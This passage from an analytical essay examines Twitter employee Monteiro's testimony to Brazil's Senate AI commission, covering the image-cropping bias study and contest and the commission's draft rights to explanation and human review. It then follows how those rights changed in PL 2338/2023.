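The researchers also checked complaints that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. In each group, it cropped about three in every hundred images to somewhere other than the head, usually to a detail such as the number on a sports shirt. They found no evidence of the suspected bias.

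Monteiro told the commission that the study had confirmed unfair treatment, although the discrepancies were small. He had just said that machine learning could affect hundreds of millions of tweets a day. At that scale, even a slight preference in any one photograph affects a great many people.

The researchers traced part of the problem to the algorithm always choosing the single highest-scoring point, which meant that a tiny difference between two faces could decide which one was cropped out of the preview. That explanation was useful to engineers but would have been little comfort to the person cropped out. The researchers concluded that measures of fairness could not capture the whole harm and recommended replacing the automatic crop with something that gave users more control.

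Monteiro placed the complaints in October 2020, as Twitter did, but they had spread widely in September. He said the company published its assessment shortly afterwards. It was published on 19 May 2021, about eight months later. By then Twitter had promised to rely less on automatic cropping, tested uncropped photographs in March and introduced them for all its phone users in early May. His account suggests that the published study led to the change, but the change came first, though the researchers may have shared their results inside the company earlier.

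Monteiro described the August 2021 contest correctly. Twitter released the cropping model and offered prizes to outsiders who could find further harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them gradually to see what raised their scores. The model gave higher scores to faces that were younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it disadvantaged people with white hair and favoured English over Arabic script. Monteiro reasonably concluded that Twitter could not find such problems alone.

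Only some of the tools he proposed suited the photo-cropping case. Audits and openness to outside researchers worked well. Explanations for each affected person would have achieved very little, and a Brazilian user might have struggled to invoke Article 20, since it is doubtful that the article covers decisions about cropping a photograph. The remedy was to change the product and let people choose how their own pictures looked. According to Senado Federal, Monteiro partly conceded this point, saying that explainability was worth investing in but that the most effective applications of responsible machine learning might come from changing the product itself.

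His example also depended on Twitter's willingness to investigate itself. Its machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had published the cropping results and organised the contest. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in early November, less than six months after Monteiro's speech, the company dismissed Chowdhury and almost all of her team. The LGPD did not require Twitter to keep such a team or to publish its research.

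## What the commission's draft and the later bill contain

The commission of jurists had to decide which of Twitter's voluntary practices, if any, the law should make compulsory. It delivered its draft law to Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco on 6 December 2022, nearly seven months after Monteiro spoke. The draft contained an explicit right to an explanation, broader in several respects than the one Monteiro had described. The Senate later limited that right to high-risk systems, and as of mid-2026 the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not yet voted on the bill.

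### How the commission used his testimony

The commission's final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), fills more than 900 pages of the Senate's official gazette, and most of it summarises or reproduces what outsiders told the commission. Its chapter on transparency and explainability opens with Monteiro. The commission quotes his point that a right to explanation does not mean publishing source code, and gives his full definition of the right in a footnote. It cites him again on trade secrets, where he says that the law should both balance and protect them, and that citizens do not seem to need the details of the code.

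The chapter includes Monteiro's view of what an explanation is but leaves out his main legal claim, that the LGPD already gives people a right to one. The extract in the footnote skips the passage where he said this. The chapter also omits his regulatory toolbox and his call for stronger regulators.

### The explanation in the draft

Article 5 of the draft gives anyone affected by an AI system a right to an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction. Under Article 8, the explanation must cover the main factors behind the particular result, including:

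- the system's logic, and what the decision means for the person and is likely to lead to
- how much the system contributed to the decision
- the data used, their source and the criteria applied to the person's case, with the weight of each criterion where appropriate
- how to contest the decision
- the possibility of asking for human intervention

The person pays nothing, and the company has fifteen days to reply, with one extension of fifteen days allowed in complex cases. The reply must use language that lets the person understand the result.

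A bank could apply this rule more easily than Monteiro's definition. If an unpaid debt on file raised a home-loan applicant's interest rate, the bank would have to disclose the record, its source and how to dispute it. A general description of credit scoring would not be enough. Article 8 also requires companies to describe a decision's expected consequences, a requirement Monteiro had dropped from his definition before the hearing.

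The table compares his points with the draft.

| Point | Monteiro at the hearing | The commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Right to explanation | Already follows from the LGPD | Express right (Articles 5 and 8) |
| Suiting the recipient | Consider context, need, complexity and the possibility of challenge | Language the person can understand (Article 8); systems meant for vulnerable groups must make sense to them (Article 7) |
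| Trade secrets | Balance them against fundamental rights | No exception in Article 8; exceptions in Articles 20, 26 and 43 |
| Decisions covered | An "automated process", with no answer on partly automated decisions | Decisions, predictions and recommendations, whatever the system's share in them (Article 8) |
| Regulator | More capacity and autonomy to obtain information | An authority chosen by the executive, with power to issue rules and impose penalties (Articles 32 and 36) |
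| Impact assessment | One tool among several | Compulsory for high-risk systems (Articles 22 to 26) |
| The LGPD | The starting point | Remains in force beside the new rights (Article 44) |
| Market entry | No additional barriers | Supervised testing and possible concessions for small firms (Articles 32 and 38 to 41) |

Article 8 of the draft settles Victor Marcel Pinheiro's question about partly automated decisions. A bank could no longer avoid giving an explanation by having a clerk approve the software's recommendation. Any affected person would have the right to an explanation, so an applicant would not need to show that the system had used her personal data. The draft therefore covers the statistical inferences that Monteiro thought the LGPD might miss.

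The draft is in another respect narrower than the LGPD, because it applies only to systems that use machine learning, or logic and knowledge representation. Article 20 of the LGPD applies whatever the technique. A simple program that rejects everyone below a fixed income might therefore fall outside the draft. According to Senado Federal, Jamila Venturini had warned the commission on Panel 7 that Latin American governments use automated systems without machine learning, and that these also make decisions opaque.

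Article 8 of the draft lets people request an explanation however minor the result, whereas the right to contest a result in Article 9 requires relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person's interests. Someone could therefore ask why a service had recommended a film, or arguably why Twitter's algorithm had cropped them out of a photograph. This duty could be expensive for a service that handles hundreds of millions of posts a day, with little benefit to most users.

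### Secrecy, supervision and the LGPD

Article 8 of the draft favours disclosure more than Monteiro did, because it lacks the trade-secret exception in Article 20 of the LGPD. However, Article 20 of the draft has an exception for commercial and industrial secrecy, which limits the duty of suppliers and users of high-risk systems to provide, on request, information that helps people interpret particular results. Since Article 17 classifies credit assessment as high-risk, a bank could argue that this exception also limits the explanation it owes under Article 8. The draft leaves open which article would prevail.

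A regulator would probably have to settle such disputes. Under the draft, the authority could reclassify a system as high-risk and order an impact assessment. It could also suspend a system or fine a company up to 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. But the draft falls short of what Monteiro had asked for, because the authority's express power to demand details of a system at any time covers only public bodies, and the draft does not guarantee its autonomy from the government.

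The draft is stricter about impact assessments than Monteiro was. It would require those who supply or use high-risk systems to carry out assessments, with assessors who can work independently. The assessors would record how the system works and its test results, and update the assessment throughout the system's life. The conclusions would be public, except for trade secrets. These provisions are closer to what Diego Machado requested on Panel 9 than to Monteiro's flexible toolbox.

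Article 44 preserves rights under other laws, so a rejected borrower could rely on both the LGPD and the new act. The draft does not show whether the commission shared Monteiro's reading of the LGPD. Its members may have written an express right because they thought existing law was inadequate or because they wanted to settle the argument over its meaning, but their explanatory statement gives neither reason.

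### Human review

The commission restored human review with little encouragement from Panel 9. Miragem wanted to limit such review, Machado doubted the need for it, and Monteiro did not address it.

Under Article 10 of the draft, a person may request human intervention or review when a system's output has relevant legal effects or significantly affects her interests. The operator can refuse only if review is demonstrably impossible. In that case, it must reconsider the decision in light of her arguments by another effective means and repair any harm. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision when the result would be hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety.

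When public bodies use high-risk systems for decisions that significantly affect people, Article 21 also requires them to provide an explanation and a review by a responsible official. This would have helped people denied the pandemic emergency benefit by an algorithm.

The commission followed Miragem in limiting review to decisions with serious effects, but it did not take up his alternative, an audit of the whole system. It also did not adopt the sliding scale from the vetoed LGPD paragraph, which Filipe Medon had asked about. Review under Article 10 depends on the effect on the person, not the size of the organisation. This is a better test, because an unfair refusal by a small lender harms a borrower just as much as one by a large lender.

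Review on request would reduce the number of cases, but Pinheiro's concern about systems that make millions of decisions remains. If a system refuses a benefit to millions of people, staff could still receive more requests than they could handle. A regulator or court would have to decide when that made review "impossible". Review also achieves little if the reviewer automatically agrees with the software, so for high-risk systems, Article 20 of the draft requires measures that make human supervisors aware of this tendency and allow them to overrule the result.

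### Barriers to market entry

Monteiro ended his speech by asking legislators not to create more barriers for newcomers to the market. He also wanted them to assess a law's effects on everyone involved, because it could otherwise create imbalances of power that harmed citizens. He did not identify a duty that would have this effect or estimate what any of the duties would cost.

The concern is reasonable. A company of Twitter's size can spread the cost of documentation and complaints over far more users than a start-up can, so strict rules may protect established companies from competition. But Bolsonaro had given the needs of start-ups as one reason for vetoing human review, and that veto took a safeguard away from people. A legislature should want evidence of the cost to start-ups before it removes another safeguard.

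The draft offers newcomers some help, though most of it is optional. The authority could set different requirements for small firms and start-ups, and let companies test products under supervision in a regulatory "sandbox". It would also have to analyse the likely impact of its own rules before issuing them. But Article 8 gives a start-up lender the same fifteen days as a large bank to explain a decision.

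Other speakers made the economic argument more forcefully than Monteiro. Loren Spíndola of the software association Abes warned that drastic rules would drive companies out of Brazil and leave the country without research and development. Sergio Paulo Gallindo of the technology association Brasscom wanted "surgical" regulation, introduced as far as possible after problems had appeared. Monteiro's milder request was compatible with most of the draft.

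### From the draft to the Chamber of Deputies

Pacheco introduced the commission's draft as PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, with the articles on explanation and human review unchanged. That August, the Senate set up a temporary committee to examine it together with other AI bills, according to the report by Gomes, the committee's rapporteur. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024.

Article 5 of the amended bill gives everyone affected by an AI system rights to information about their interactions with it, to data protection and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. Article 6 reserves the rights to an explanation, to contest a result and to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. This restriction reverses a central choice of the commission, whose rapporteur, Laura Schertel Mendes, had told members that the rights applied whatever a system's level of risk, according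 to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

The change removes the duty to explain trivial recommendations, but it also makes people's rights depend on a list of categories. An earlier version of the Senate's text classified large-scale content recommendation by online platforms as high-risk, but senators removed that category before the vote. Users of a service like Twitter would therefore have no general right under the bill to learn why its algorithm promoted one post over another. The commission's condition for contesting a result, a significant effect on the person, would have been a better limit for explanations too, because it excludes trivial cases without requiring legislators to predict every system that might do serious harm.

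Monteiro's reading of the LGPD matters more under the Senate's version because Article 20 does not depend on risk categories, so it could still support a request for an explanation when a solely automated decision falls outside the high-risk list.

The Senate also gave the ANPD the task of coordinating a national system of AI regulators. This fits Monteiro's request for a stronger data protection authority, although the ANPD would need staff and money to do the work.

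In June 2026 the Chamber was still preparing its own text. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said progress depended on prior talks with the Senate. An agreement would save time because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it. In July, the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to comply with the electoral court's rules on AI for the campaign.

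In June 2026 a committee on science, technology and innovation approved a separate bill on the rights of AI consumers, which also included human review of automated decisions. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) describes the bill, which also contains transparency duties and audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. Committee approval did not make it law, but it showed that some legislators still wanted the human review that Bolsonaro had vetoed.

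### Did Monteiro influence the draft?

Article 8 of the commission's draft gives people much of what Monteiro thought they should have, but he may not have influenced it, since several speakers had already made similar points. Tainá Junquilho, a law professor, told the commission two weeks before him that explaining a system means more than showing its code. Monteiro acknowledged that Alexandre Pacheco da Silva had made this point. The computer scientists Edson Prestes and Fernanda Viégas had said that explanations should vary with the audience.

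Article 8 appears to take its wording from older sources. The phrase "criteria and procedures" comes from Article 20 of the LGPD, and the requirement to explain a system's logic and a decision's meaning and expected consequences closely follows the GDPR. The article contains neither Monteiro's formula, "logic, form and criteria", nor his four elements for tailoring an explanation. RedeGN saw a strong influence from the EU's AI Act in the later bill, but the European Commission's original 2021 proposal for that act contained no individual right to an explanation.

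Some members of the commission were probably already inclined to agree with Monteiro. Clara Iglesias Keller had asked for procedural rights at its first meeting. She, Bruno Bioni and Danilo Doneda were three of the five coordinators of the subgroups that prepared the draft. Monteiro had drawn on Bioni's work in his thesis, so a resemblance between the thesis and the draft may reflect Bioni's influence on both.

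The commission also received more than a hundred written contributions and held an international seminar. Its chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, said the text reflected a consensus, or at least the average of the opinions the commission had gathered. The members approved the text unanimously. They evidently found Monteiro's definition useful, since they placed it at the start of their chapter on explainability. His testimony most likely strengthened a view that many of them already held.

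### The weight of company voices

Monteiro was the only speaker on Panel 9 who worked for a technology company. Ten of the 44 speakers on the first nine panels came from companies or business associations, according to the affiliations Senado Federal lists. Seven of the ten spoke on the two panels about economic benefits and experience in particular sectors. Four of the sixteen people announced for the last three panels also came from companies or business associations, including one from Meta. The count includes Monteiro, whom the commission listed under both Twitter and Data Privacy Brasil, but excludes lawyers in private practice, some of whom may represent companies.

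Business was well represented at the hearings, but university teachers formed the largest group. The figures don't measure how much attention the commission paid to each speaker, or how much companies later achieved by lobbying senators.

There is a good case for hearing from a company's employee about duties that would bind the company. João Paulo Cândia Veiga of the University of São Paulo told the commission that companies did not know how to design procedures for AI ethics and risk, and were asking academics for help. Monteiro could describe a company that had tested its own system, found a problem and changed its product. No other speaker on his panel offered such an example from inside a company.

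A company's employee has reason to present its voluntary efforts favourably and to prefer flexible duties, and listeners may be unable to check the account. Monteiro's account of the photo-cropping case, for example, was misleading about the order of events. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, had told the commission that companies that stand to profit from AI products should not simply regulate themselves.

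The commission was right to hear Monteiro, since he declared who employed him, and other speakers could challenge him. But it could have learned more from him. None of the members who questioned Panel 9 asked what it would cost Twitter to explain its decisions, or which rules would keep a competitor out of the market.
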